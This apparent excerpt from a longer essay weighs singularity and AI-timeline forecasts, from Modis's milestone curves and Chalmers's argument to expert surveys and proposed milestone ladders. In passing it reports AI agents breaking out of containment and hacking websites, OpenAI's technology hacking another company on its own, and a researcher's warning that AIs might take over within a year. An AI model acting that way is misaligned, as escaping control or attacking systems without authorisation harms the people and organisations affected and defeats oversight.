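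The forecaster Theodore Modis has worked with such lists for more than twenty years. *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence* (Modis, 2025) starts with 128 events since people first controlled fire. Most come from Carl Sagan's Cosmic Calendar, a Nobel-winning biochemist, Modis with a colleague, and ChatGPT, whose 25 suggestions he checked and edited. He groups events that fall close together into 14 milestones and treats all 14 as equally important.

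Modis defines a milestone's importance as the complexity it adds multiplied by the time until the next one. If every milestone is equally important, the complexity each adds depends only on the gap that follows it, and halving the gap doubles the complexity. Modis therefore infers complexity from the dates without measuring it separately.

Kurzweil expects the acceleration to continue through this century, but Modis fits a bell-shaped curve that peaks at about the present. The latest milestone is AI, which Modis dates to 2023. He expects the next between 2050 and 2052, another between 2085 and 2092, and longer gaps after that. He suggests that the milestone of the 2050s might combine advances in bioengineering, neuroscience, nanotechnology and quantum computing. That would put much of the transhumanist programme outside the near term, but his choice of fields doesn't follow from the curve.

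Modis has also raised the most damaging doubt about his own method. In 2012, just after someone told him that Facebook belonged on his list of milestones, he pointed out that people remember recent events better than old ones. That alone could make milestones seem to crowd towards the present, whenever the present is. He now thinks the problem is small, because the shape of his curve depends mostly on the six milestones since the Renaissance, a period too recent for anyone to have forgotten a major one.

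That reply creates another problem, because six milestones have only five gaps between them, which is very little evidence for choosing between a curve that keeps rising and one that is about to fall. If historians later count AI's solutions to famous mathematical problems in 2026 as a separate milestone, the latest gap will be three years instead of nearly thirty, and the curve will point upwards again. Lists like these are too flexible to support either Kurzweil's acceleration or Modis's slowdown.

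### Chalmers's three premises

The philosopher David Chalmers makes a case that needs no curve. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, restated Good's argument so that anyone who rejects the conclusion has to say which step is wrong. He uses "AI" for a system at least as intelligent as an average person, "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent person, and "AI++" for one at least as far beyond that person as that person is beyond a mouse. The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

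1. There will be AI before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.
4. So there will be AI++ before too long.

"Before long" means within centuries, and "soon after" means within decades. Each line includes the condition "absent defeaters", where a defeater is anything that stops people or machines from using their ability to create intelligent systems, such as a nuclear war, a ban or a lack of interest.

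The philosopher Massimo Pigliucci, writing about one of Chalmers's talks on the website of the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, complained that Chalmers refused to define AI, AI+ or AI++. Chalmers's 2010 paper does define them, though the definitions assume that intelligence is a single, measurable thing. Chalmers also shows that the argument can do without this assumption. It requires only an ability, such as programming, that helps a system build others with more of that ability, and that brings with it improvements in other abilities people care about, such as scientific reasoning.

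Chalmers gives two arguments for premise 1, the claim that AI is coming. The first is that the brain is a machine, so people should eventually be able to emulate it. The second is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so designers with foresight should be able to do it much faster. Most of the older critics attack this premise. Dreyfus and the physicist Roger Penrose denied that a computer could reproduce human thought, and the philosopher John Searle held that even a perfect simulation of a brain might have no mind. Chalmers answers that an AI need not be an ordinary computer, and that only behaviour matters for this argument, since a machine that acts superintelligently will transform the world whether or not it has a mind. Premise 1 is much harder to deny now than it was in 2010, when Chalmers said he would be surprised to see human-level AI within three decades.

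Premise 2, the step from AI to AI+, requires people to build the first AI by what Chalmers calls an extendible method, one they can easily improve to get more intelligent systems. Having children produces human-level intelligence, but parents can't easily improve the method. Brain emulation has a similar drawback, because a more accurate copy of a brain is no cleverer than the original. Machine learning is extendible, since developers can improve the algorithm or train for longer. A critic who rejects this premise has to believe that the limit of what people can build lies exactly at the human level, which would be a strange coincidence.

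The step from AI+ to AI++ (premise 3) is the one most open to doubt. It relies on the claim that a gain in intelligence always brings a proportionate gain in design ability. Chalmers calls this the proportionality thesis, and Thorstad attacks it. If a 10 per cent gain instead led to a 5 per cent gain, then 2.5 per cent, and so on, intelligence would level off about 21 per cent above where it started. Critics before Thorstad mostly did not address the thesis. A journal published 26 responses to Chalmers, and none concentrated on it, which he found mildly disappointing, as he wrote in a reply also called *The Singularity*. He counted seven wholehearted sceptics among them, four of whom did not really engage with his premises.

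The AI researcher Drew McDermott came closest, objecting that a series of ever smaller gains reaches a limit. Chalmers correctly replied that his argument defines each new system as better than the last by at least a fixed amount. But the dispute is about whether designers can keep producing such systems.

A teacher in one of Chalmers's audiences parodied Good's argument for an intelligence explosion. Teaching people to teach is a kind of teaching, so a "superteacher" could train even better teachers, and there should be a "teaching explosion". Nobody expects one, since a teacher who is 10 per cent better doesn't reliably produce pupils who are 10 per cent better at teaching, and human brains limit how far the process could go. The parody has the same form as Good's argument, so that form alone can't establish an intelligence explosion, and proponents need evidence about designing AI in particular.

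Chalmers thinks increases in computing speed could produce much of a singularity's effect even if the proportionality thesis fails. Suppose researchers take two years of working time to double the speed of computers, and the researchers are themselves programs running on those computers. The first doubling takes two years, the next takes one, the next six months, and infinitely many fit into four years. Physical limits rule out infinitely many doublings, as Chalmers says, and faster-thinking designers would not speed up the construction of chip factories. But computing speed could still increase greatly in a short time.

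The argument supports transhumanism much less. Chalmers counts people with sufficiently powerful brain implants as AI+, but he expects the biological part of the brain to hold them back, and he suspects enhancement will be at best the first stage of an intelligence explosion. In his cautious timetable for brain emulation, he allows the rest of this century for simulating individual cells well, another century for the remaining structure of the brain, and a third century for the body and its surroundings.

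### No law of physics in the way

Other proponents make an engineering argument. Brains exist, so the laws of physics permit human-level intelligence, and it would be surprising if evolution had stopped near the upper limit. Once people know that a goal is possible, they can split it into stages and work on each one. Kurzweil described three stages for copying the brain's design. Researchers would first slice and scan a frozen brain, then improve the scanners that work on living brains, and finally send billions of robots no bigger than blood cells through the brain's capillaries. He expected such robots to be viable by 2030. Other transhumanists wrote more detailed plans, including a 2008 roadmap for whole brain emulation.

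These plans partly answer the charge that there are no milestones, because anyone can check whether researchers have completed a stage. They are also specific enough for experts to criticise. Linden, for instance, thought the spaces in the brain were too small for Kurzweil's robots to move around in. But a list of stages gives only their order, not their dates, and a plan can show that something is possible without showing that it is likely.

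The mathematician Sergiu Klainerman objects that people can build all the parts and still fail to get the whole. In *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, Klainerman (2026) accepts that several systems already improve themselves in limited ways. AlphaZero learned chess and Go by playing against itself. The Darwin Gödel Machine rewrites its own coding software and tests the changes. AlphaEvolve has proposed improvements to algorithms used to train the language model it runs on. But he denies that any of this comes close to general intelligence that keeps improving itself without people.

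Klainerman compares the problem to making life from ordinary chemicals. After seventy years, chemists can produce many of the components of a cell but cannot get them to sustain one another. In one experiment on making lipids, adding another compound sharply reduced the yield. Klainerman also asks what training objective could have led to the discovery of calculus or quantum mechanics. He expects people to keep supplying the major new ideas in AI for the foreseeable future.

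The comparison with chemistry is weaker than it looks. A cell doesn't work if it lacks an essential part, but people can do the parts of AI research that AI can't yet do. Developers can therefore automate one task at a time and measure whether the whole programme gets faster. Medical researchers have much less freedom to work this way, because treatments given to the same body can interfere with one another, and this may take years to discover. Klainerman's objection therefore applies better to reversing ageing than to the case he was discussing.

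### Being wrong in public

Some forecasters now give a date, explain how they reached it and say so when they change their minds. This is more respectable than turning an "if" into a "then" without noticing, which Nordmann complained of. In 1996 Yudkowsky used trends in computer hardware to predict a singularity by 2021. Well before that date he marked the page with the prediction "obsolete" and no longer endorsed the date or the argument from hardware. More recently, AI 2027 set out a scenario with dated predictions and has since graded its own work.

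The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects superintelligence by 2030. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) answers critics of that forecast, beginning with a reader who uses AI at work every day and sees nothing like it happening. Patel had argued for the previous year and a half that AI models lack basic learning abilities and are less productive as a result, so he is not a reflexive enthusiast.

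All this makes the forecasts easier to check, but no more likely to be true. A precise date can come from a poor model, and a forecaster who keeps revising can defend a bad idea indefinitely. Modis, for example, had expected the next milestone around 2033, so by his own reckoning AI came ten years early. He added it to the data, fitted the curve again and concluded that the new results reinforced his view. Corrections are most informative when forecasters say beforehand which result would make them abandon the idea rather than just move the date.

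The practice also suits AI better than biology. Patel's forecast will succeed or fail within about four years. Kurzweil's forecast of tiny robots also has a deadline of 2030, and it is specific enough to be proved wrong. But a forecast that people born today will live to 150 could not come true until the 2170s.

### The people building it

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has made some of the boldest claims that the Singularity is near. In *The Gentle Singularity*, published in June 2025, he wrote, "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started." Elon Musk had said something similar that February. Altman's main reason was that AI already helped researchers build better AI, which he called "a larval version of recursive self-improvement". He added that income from AI was paying for more data centres, and that robots might one day build other robots.

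The essay also contains checkable predictions. Altman thought systems that could "figure out novel insights" would probably arrive in 2026, and that robots able to do tasks in the real world might arrive in 2027. The first prediction has come true. In September 2026, as Klainerman recounts, OpenAI used as many as 10,000 AI agents to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, a mathematical question that carries a Millennium Prize.

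But the change Altman describes may be too gentle to count as a Singularity. He expects people in the 2030s to go on loving their families and swimming in lakes, and thinks the change will probably feel "impressive but manageable" to those living through it. If people can manage it, they have not lost the ability to foresee or steer events. Altman could be right about the technology, and the result could still be very fast progress rather than a Singularity.

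Altman's use of the word "singularity" has also been inconsistent. Kahn (2025), in *Past the event horizon?*, reported fierce arguments over his 2025 claim about the event horizon. In July 2026, according to ABC7's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026), Altman said that the Singularity was already here, days after OpenAI's technology had hacked another company on its own. In December he said that humanity was "on the eve of the singularity". The first and last statements are compatible, because an event horizon comes before a singularity, but the July statement contradicts the December one. Sanders (2026), in *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near*, points out that the Singularity has no agreed measurable threshold, which makes all three statements very hard to refute.

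In the same December interview, Altman called for restraint. He was not very confident that developers could "push the button on full RSI" (recursive self-improvement) without something going wrong for people, and he wanted limits on how fast and how far it could go. He also wanted governments to limit how much more intelligent than people AI may become, so that people can still understand it and predict what will happen. *Sam Altman says the singularity is near* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Altman wants AI companies to agree on common limits. He called himself a "natural-born tech accelerationist" and said he had found this conclusion hard to accept.

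Altman's request for limits on self-improvement is some evidence that he means what he says. He gains from saying that AI will soon become enormously powerful, because OpenAI needs investors who expect this. But the limits could slow the company down, and asking for them would be an odd way to sell a product. Klainerman notes that the head of Anthropic, a direct competitor, also called for slower development that autumn.

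The evidence isn't strong, though. Limits on every company would do less harm to one that is already ahead, and a company gives up nothing by asking for them until someone enforces them. The chief executives of OpenAI and Anthropic both signed a 2023 statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war, and both companies went on building more powerful models. Even if Altman is completely sincere, that shows only what he believes, though his belief deserves some weight because he sees models and results that outsiders cannot.

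Altman's statements give transhumanists less support. In 2025 he imagined that by 2035 a breakthrough in materials might lead within a year to "true high-bandwidth brain-computer interfaces", and that some people would choose to "plug in". In December 2026 he predicted an end to the common cold and thought AI might design nanobots, but admitted that experts disagree widely about how much AI can speed up biology when experiments are slow and data are scarce. Yet his proposal for keeping AI safe relies on people improving as well. He said its limits need not last for ever "because I think people will get smarter". If AI advances much faster than people's understanding, the limits will have to last far longer than he hopes.

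## Views between the two

Many people accept that AI is improving fast but draw more moderate conclusions than enthusiasts. Some expect its effects to take decades to spread. Others expect machines to overtake people long before medicine or implants transform the human body. Still others think the Singularity has already begun and will never have a clear starting date.

### Fast machines, slow institutions

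Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *AI as Normal Technology*, argue that even very capable AI will take decades to change the economy. The two computer scientists don't mean that AI is trivial, since they count electricity and the internet as normal too. They mean that it will spread as those technologies did, with people in control. Their argument separates three things that forecasters often run together:

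- methods, such as large language models, which determine what AI can do in principle;
- applications, the products that make a method useful, such as a coding agent built on a language model;
- adoption, in which people and organisations start to use those products and change how they work.

Methods can improve within months, but adoption is much slower. Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, divides adoption into two stages. Users first learn to work with a product, and then whole organisations restructure around it, which takes decades. When electricity arrived, factory owners tried to replace the steam engine with it and leave everything else alone, which didn't work. They took about 40 years to learn that electric power can go wherever a machine needs it, and that they could therefore rearrange the whole factory around the assembly line. Narayanan thinks this restructuring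 has barely begun for AI, even in software engineering.

One cause of delay is that AI agents have become more capable much faster than they have become reliable. Suppose two agents each get 70 per cent of their tasks right. One always succeeds on the same tasks, so a company can give it those and leave the rest to people. The other fails at random, so somebody has to check everything it does. Narayanan found that the usual tests give both agents the same score.

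The theory that AI is a normal technology is compatible with very rapid progress in the laboratory. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, say that a new breakthrough should not make anyone more sceptical of the theory. They then thought researchers were nowhere close to recursive self-improvement. By July 2026 Narayanan considered it achievable, but still denied that it would lead automatically to superintelligence or put everyone out of work. He pointed out that a system might count as self-improving if it merely tried many small changes to its own design and kept those that worked, which is very different from replacing the creativity of every AI researcher in the world.

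His doubts about AI's creativity now look wrong. In the same talk he said that language models seemed nowhere close to the great feats of human scientific invention, but by the end of November AI had helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis. He did expect AI to do best where people can check the answer, as they can with a proof. Still, anyone who had found that proof without AI would have been considered very creative.

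A deeper problem with the electricity comparison is that electricity could not help anyone redesign a factory, whereas AI may be able to connect a company's software, rewrite its procedures and train its staff. *AI is not a normal technology* (theahura, 2026) reduces the whole dispute to whether AI can eventually do everything people can do, including managing other AIs. That is too simple, because even a machine with every human ability would have to wait for a parliament to change the law. But such a machine could remove many of the delays that slowed electrification.

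The forum post *Is "AI as Normal Technology" a misnomer?* argues that "normal" is the wrong word if the theory allows for machines taking over much of human work within a few decades. This is a fair complaint, and it makes the disagreement with the enthusiasts look more like one about speed.

Narayanan and Kapoor say what would count against their thesis. They admit that it is more likely to be wrong if developers achieve recursive self-improvement, and that it would then probably be completely wrong. They also predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events or at persuading others to act against their own interests. The forecasting prediction was still holding in May 2026. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, AI was by then approaching the combined forecast of users on the forecasting site Metaculus but was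 still far behind the site's professionals. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026) also puts the professionals ahead of individual bots. It cautions against trusting papers that claim parity, because they tested models on questions already settled, and the answers may have leaked.

But AI could beat every human forecaster and still take decades to change the economy, so this is a poor test of Narayanan and Kapoor's main claim. A better test is whether a large profession reorganises itself around AI within about five years. Thompson quotes the AI researcher François Chollet as saying that AI could not yet do any 2022 job from end to end, and the first clear exception would be an early sign that the claim may be wrong. Narayanan and Kapoor call their view "as much a prescription as a prediction", so even if AI did transform the economy in five years, they could defend their view by saying that people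 had failed to manage AI properly.

### Machines soon, bodies much later

Some of these delays slow changes to the human body much more than they slow progress in machines. Narayanan notes that the hard part of developing a treatment is often the clinical trials, which can require thousands of people and take 10 to 15 years. On that schedule, even a drug that an AI designed perfectly in January 2027 would reach patients between 2037 and 2042, just too late to count as near-term. A person can therefore expect machines to outdo human scientists by 2030 and still expect to age much as their parents did.

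The theoretical computer scientist Scott Aaronson came to hold part of this view from the opposite starting point. In *The Singularity Is Far*, Aaronson (2008) had no moral quarrel with Kurzweil. He wrote that he would hesitate for about five seconds before pressing a button that would end loneliness, disease and death. But he did not expect such a button soon, and at that time he thought human-level AI was as far away as the transformation of the human body. If forced to guess, he thought it would take "many more centuries or millennia".

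Aaronson's main reason came from his own field, where people can often state a problem perfectly but have no idea how to solve it. He had learned to ask which easier question somebody would have to answer first. For both "How can we stop death?" and "How can we build a human-level AI?", there were plenty of easier questions that nobody could answer. Yudkowsky replied in the comments that Aaronson was confusing ignorance of how to build AI with knowledge that it was far off. He wrote that atomic energy had looked fifty years away or impossible even when it was five years away.

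Yudkowsky turned out to be right about AI, since developers bypassed most of the easier questions by training large networks. But his argument shows only that such dates are hard to predict, so it gives no reason to expect a cure for ageing soon. Aaronson's argument still works well for brain uploading, where nobody has found a similar shortcut.

In the 2008 essay, Aaronson also disputes Vinge's idea that people could no more understand superhuman minds than animals can understand people. Any computer above a fairly low threshold can simulate any other, though perhaps very slowly, so he thought people could follow a much faster mind by replaying its history in "extreme slow motion". That may be true in principle, but it would not help anyone keep control, because following one day in the life of a mind that ran 10,000 times faster than ours would take about 27 years.

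Anyone who expects advanced AI soon but major changes to the human body much later is making two predictions, and either could be wrong. AI progress might stall for a decade, or AI might speed up medical research so much that several treatments for ageing go from design to approval in two or three years, perhaps because regulators accept simulations in place of some trials.

### A Singularity without a starting date

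Aaronson has since changed his mind about AI more than almost any other critic. Aaronson (2026), in *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, recalls that twenty years earlier even his most sceptical colleagues would have told people to panic when AI agents broke out of containment and hacked websites, or when AI solved one of the Millennium Prize problems. By September 2026 he thought "the wild prophecies have come true".

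Tabarrok (2026), in *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, quotes a passage from that post in which Aaronson says the Singularity has already started but is "wildly unevenly distributed". Aaronson still unloads the dishwasher, but he doubts that anyone will ever again need him to prove a theorem. Aaronson (2026) reports in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen* that in November, Anthropic and OpenAI released separate proofs on the same day of a conjecture in his field that had been open since the late 1970s. Three days later, he said the past week had looked and felt much as he had always imagined the start of an AI singularity, a remark that Alvy (2026) translated into Spanish in *Singulari-ya*.

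Others reached the same conclusion that autumn. In *Import AI 477*, Clark (2026) writes that "we're in the early stages of the singularity", introducing a speech in which he told economists and bankers at the International Monetary Fund's meeting in Bangkok to expect rapid change. Clark co-founded Anthropic, so his opinion calls for the same caution as Altman's. Bauschard (2026), in *We Are Already Entering the Singularity*, argues from the events of a single week in November, including the Riemann proof and a historian's use of AI to name the likely artist of an anonymous 1808 sketchbook in 22 minutes. Smith (2026), in *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?*, also doubts that people should be arguing about whether a sudden explosion is near, though he does not say that the Singularity has begun.

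Aaronson asks whether, if he had been shown the past few weeks' news twenty years ago, he would have agreed that it looked like the beginning of an AI Singularity. He answers "yes, absolutely". This test is useful because it stops sceptics from demanding a new sign each time AI produces the last one. But Aaronson relies on memory for what people would have said, and his own 2008 essay mentions none of these signs.

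The test also measures surprise, which can mislead. Someone in 2006 who heard that AI had solved a Millennium Prize problem would probably have assumed that it could do most office jobs from start to finish. That assumption was wrong, so they would have misjudged what the news meant for people outside mathematics.

"No backsies" also makes the claim very hard to refute. If AI progress stopped next year, Aaronson could still say that the Singularity had started, even if it had changed little outside a few professions. Those who think it has begun ought to accept a later test. They will have been wrong about 2026 if, by 2040, AI has mattered about as much as electricity did and people have been able to follow and direct the changes.

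### What the surveys found

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey from April and May 2026 that asked forecasters almost exactly that question about 2040. It used a scale that ranks technologies by their effect on society, with credit cards at level 7, electricity at level 8, agriculture at level 9 and the rise of humans at level 10. On average, the experts gave AI a 35 per cent chance of being at level 8 by 2040 and the same chance of being at level 9 or 10.

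The panel also included superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting world events. According to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), most of them qualified through their results in earlier forecasting tournaments. They proved their skill, but on geopolitical questions that resolved much sooner than 2040. Their answers on this scale were nearly the same as the experts'.

The same survey asked when artificial general intelligence (AGI) would arrive. It defined AGI as a commercial system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90 per cent of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of a human worker. The median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. If that happened, the median date was 2050, with a 25 per cent chance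 by 2039. Multiplying the 80 and 25 per cent figures gives a rough chance of 20 per cent by 2039, and so slightly less within the next ten years.

Grace and colleagues (2024) surveyed 2,778 AI researchers for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* in late 2023, well before AI had solved any famous mathematical problem. One question described an argument for an intelligence explosion, that once AI does nearly all research and development, technological progress could become more than ten times faster within five years. Most of those who answered thought the argument had at least about an even chance of being broadly right.

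The dates in these surveys vary enormously with the question:

| What has to happen | Who answered | Median date |
|---|---|---|
| AI succeeds 80 per cent of the time on software tasks that take an expert eight hours or more | Forecasting Research Institute panel, 2026 | 2030 (experts), 2028 (superforecasters), 2037 (public) |
| AI meets the AGI definition above, assuming it does so before 2100 | The same panel | 2050 (experts), 2047 (superforecasters) |
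| Machines can do every task better and more cheaply than workers | AI researchers, 2023 | 2047 |
| Machines can do every occupation better and more cheaply than workers | AI researchers, 2023 | 2116 |

Much of the variation comes from the word "every". Software tasks are among the things AI does best, but a question about every occupation depends on the last one AI learns to do. Adding a condition about cost makes the date later. So does asking what a panel will agree on, because people may still disagree after the machine exists. Questions about a panel's judgement can also confuse the people who report the results. One such question asked panelists to predict a later judgement, and the institute revised both its report and the forum post *Introducing LEAP* after a blogger explained an error in how the results were reported.

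Researchers who answered about tasks gave a date of 2047, and those who answered about occupations gave 2116. This 69-year gap is harder to explain. An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that can do every task better and more cheaply should be able to do every occupation. Perhaps "occupation" makes people picture a whole surgeon or teacher, while "task" makes them picture something small enough to automate. Quoting only one of these dates gives a very partial picture of what researchers believed.

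Forecasters who follow AI closely often predict a less demanding milestone. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) predicts when the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding, which could happen long before AI outperforms professionals in every office job. FutureSearch compares several forecasters' predictions of when AI will do most purely cognitive work better, faster and more cheaply than people, but acknowledges that this definition fits some of their forecasts only loosely. At the extreme end, *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano said in November that AIs might take over within 6 to 12 months.

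In Anthropic's surveys of October 2026, *The AI expectations gap*, 91 per cent of the company's staff who responded expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, against 39 per cent of US adults. The two groups mostly agreed about what AI could already do, so the gap came from what they expected in the next few years. Anthropic's staff see unreleased models, but they also have a professional and financial stake in the answer. A Nobel-level discovery is also a lower bar than the panel's. A machine could make one in chemistry and still be unable to run a school, so someone could consistently expect the discovery by 2030 and AGI in 2050.

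The public's hopes are closer to transhumanism than to the Singularity. When Anthropic (2026) surveyed nearly 52,000 Americans, 48 per cent put curing diseases such as cancer and Alzheimer's among their top three hopes for AI, compared with 23 per cent for technological progress in general.

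## What would count as a concrete milestone

People who expect a Singularity by 2036 and their critics disagree about what counts as a milestone. A critic can accept dozens of impressive results from the past year and still deny that any of them was a milestone.

In *AGI is not a milestone* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor, who expect AI to spread slowly, judge AGI against the atomic bomb. The bomb made sense as the Manhattan Project's goal because its explosion was unmistakable and it changed the world at once. They argue that AGI would have neither property. But an intermediate milestone doesn't need to have an immediate impact. The first controlled nuclear chain reaction, in Chicago in 1942, changed few people's lives that week, yet it was excellent evidence that a bomb was coming.

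A good milestone passes four tests:

- Someone defines it in advance, precisely enough for both sides to agree on whether it has happened.
- The public, or at least an independent evaluator, can observe it.
- It lies on the causal path to the goal, so reaching it helps to bring the goal about.
- It is likelier if the prediction is right than if it is wrong.

The Chicago reactor met every requirement except public observation, because the project was secret. An event is evidence for a claim only if it is more likely when the claim is true than when it is false. The other requirements guard against mistakes in judging that difference, such as choosing the event after it has happened, taking a company's word for it, or giving credit for a shortcut that doesn't lead to further progress.

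### How far one event should move a reader

Suppose a reader gives a 10 per cent chance to an intelligence explosion by 2036, or odds of 1 to 9. The reader thinks some event has a 60 per cent chance of happening by the end of 2027 if the explosion is coming, and a 15 per cent chance if it isn't. The likelihood ratio is 60 to 15, or 4. If the event happens, the reader multiplies the odds by 4, and they become 4 to 9, or about 31 per cent. If it doesn't happen, the likelihood ratio is 40 to 85, and the reader's estimate falls from 10 per cent to about 5.

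Even a spectacular event can be weak evidence for a prediction if it would probably happen anyway. If an event has a 95 per cent chance of happening when the prediction is right and a 90 per cent chance when it is wrong, a reader who gave the prediction a 10 per cent chance should raise that only to 10.5 per cent after seeing the event. Faster computer chips next year are an event of this kind. To raise the same reader's estimate to 50 per cent, an event would have to be nine times as likely if the prediction is right as if it is wrong.

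Two events with a ratio of 4 each would raise the reader's estimate to 64 per cent, but only if the events are independent. When two companies' models prove the same theorem on the same day, the second proof adds little evidence, because much the same training methods probably produced both.

The probabilities are judgements, so the arithmetic can't settle a dispute, but it shows where people disagree. A critic who says that a famous proof is no evidence of a coming explosion has to believe that the proof was just as likely if no explosion is coming.

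The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario AI 2027, recently made a large update of this kind. Its model simulates many possible futures. In August 2026, even the group's most aggressive forecast gave less than a 4 per cent chance that AI would be speeding up AI progress by 1.7 times or more in November. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) explains that METR's November report on Anthropic then implied a speedup of about that size. The forecasters threw out the simulated futures that didn't match. In those that remained, the median date for a superhuman AI researcher, roughly an AI that could replace a company's human researchers, was February 2027. As in the reader's calculation, mostly fast futures remained because the observed event is common in them and rare in slow ones.

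There are two reasons to update less than that. First, the event is uncertain, since METR would not have been surprised if the overall pace were anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate. Second, a model that gave the event such a low probability may be wrong, in which case the futures it still allows are a poor guide. Lifland and colleagues looked for the error but reached no strong conclusion. They also made simpler extrapolations, most of which gave dates between mid-2027 and mid-2028.

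### Chess and conversation

In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter guessed that any program able to beat everyone at chess would have to be generally intelligent. If he had been right, such a program would have been very strong evidence of general intelligence. But when IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, it could do nothing except play chess, and it relied heavily on searching about 200 million positions a second.

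Computer mastery of chess also did little to bring about general intelligence. The AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra (2026), in *Six milestones for AI automation*, notes that a computer playing alone now wins more games per dollar than a computer with a human partner. Machines have therefore surpassed people at chess about as completely as possible, with little effect on the rest of the economy.

The Turing test, which Alan Turing proposed in 1950, asks a judge to converse in writing with a person and a machine and decide which is the person. Many people treated it as a marker of human-level intelligence, and Kurzweil has a bet on it with the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor. Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, gave judges five minutes to talk to both. When the researchers told OpenAI's GPT-4.5 to adopt a humanlike persona, judges picked it as the human 73 per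 cent of the time. A perfect imitation would score 50 per cent, so the judges must have been relying on misleading cues. The test does not measure general intelligence, since GPT-4o, a baseline in the study, scored 21 per cent, slightly below the 23 per cent for ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s.

People also disagree about when a machine passed the Turing test. In *A Rigorous Turing Test*, Temtsin, Kaber and Proudfoot (2025) followed Turing's instructions closely and set no time limit, and only one participant mistook the language model for a person. By September 2026, judges were doing much worse, even in Finnish. *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026) predicted that Finnish language and culture would give the model away, but in 36 games the judges' final answers were right 17 times, wrong 16 times and undecided 3 times. The sample is too small to rule out judges being right as much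 as two-thirds of the time.

Little changed when the Turing test was passed, whichever date one chooses for that. Narayanan and Kapoor think this usually happens with behavioural tests, because developers learn to build systems that pass them without having the humanlike qualities the tests were supposed to detect. A famous test gives developers a reason to look for the easiest way to pass it, which makes a pass weaker evidence. But the Turing test was a better marker than chess, because the large language models that passed it also write software and prove theorems, whereas Deep Blue's methods led to very little outside games.

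### Moving the goalposts, and counting everything

Enthusiasts complain that whenever AI reaches a milestone, critics decide it never mattered. Daniel Kokotajlo makes a version of this complaint in the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), where he says that one supposed limit of AI after another has been overcome in the past decade. He takes two remaining limits seriously: AI's difficulty in learning continually from experience, and the huge amount of data it needs.

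Dropping a marker is sometimes reasonable, as it was for chess after Deep Blue showed that the game takes less general intelligence than people had assumed. But a critic who has dropped three markers in a row has reason to doubt their own judgment about what requires intelligence, and should be less confident in the fourth.

Critics make the opposite complaint, that proponents count any advance as a sign of the Singularity. Vinge's notes for a talk, *The Technological Singularity* (2010), are a good example. When friends asked whether the Singularity was on schedule, he answered that it was still the most likely outcome short of catastrophe. His evidence included faster supercomputers, the spread of statistical methods through the sciences, people's use of the cloud, and networks of sensors. He felt he was watching "not a trend, but an avalanche". But hundreds of thousands of researchers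 were working on the technologies he listed, so there would be advances every year whether or not a Singularity was coming. A 1993 version of his essay, *Technological Singularity*, did better by naming the automation of increasingly high-level jobs as a symptom to watch for. People can observe such automation, though Vinge did not say how high-level the jobs would have to be.

A fixed checklist is better than a mass of news, but it can also seem to show progress whatever happens. *Alan's ASI indicators (first 50)* lists 50 signs of artificial superintelligence and records news that counts towards them. With so many signs, some will gather supporting news in almost any future, and one item from November 2026 about Anthropic's biology research counts towards two.

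The best protection against both habits is to commit publicly to a prediction beforehand. *My AI Predictions for 2027* (2025), by a sceptic of the AI 2027 scenario, predicts that by the end of 2027 AI will not have fully automated AI research and will not be "meaningfully self-improving". The second prediction could be defended even if AI did improve itself, because "meaningfully" is open to interpretation. The first is much better because it almost directly contradicts what Lifland and colleagues now expect for the same year if companies don't deliberately slow down.

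### A ladder for AI

AGI is a poor milestone because the term has too many meanings. METR's *AGI* quotes a 1997 definition that required systems to be usable in "essentially any phase of industrial or military operations" that would otherwise need human intelligence. OpenAI's 2018 definition required systems to outperform people at most economically valuable work. Narayanan and Kapoor object that OpenAI's definition describes the world rather than the machine. An AI can't do a medical researcher's whole job, however capable it is, if people won't let it run large experiments on patients.

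The AI policy researcher Helen Toner thinks people should retire the term. Toner (2026) advises anyone who predicts a sudden change to name the specific milestone that will trigger it and explain why. The AI Futures Project has done this, and its main milestones form a ladder:

- Automated coder: an AI so good at coding that the leading AI company would sooner lose its human software engineers than write code without AI.
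- Superhuman AI researcher: the point at which a company would rather fire all its human researchers and rely only on AI researchers than have a team of the world's best human researchers with no AI.
- Top-expert-dominating AI: an AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

The first definition comes from *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, the second from Lifland and colleagues, and the third from the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

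The December 2025 model defines each milestone more precisely. Automated coders working alone, on 5 per cent of the company's computing power, must get as much done as human coders without AI. A superhuman AI researcher must also match the best human's "research taste", the skill of choosing directions, selecting experiments and learning from them. An AI that dominates top experts must be able to automate 95 per cent of remote jobs in the United States, given a large technology company's resources and three months to prepare. Superintelligence, the highest milestone, must exceed the best humans by twice as much as they exceed the median professional.

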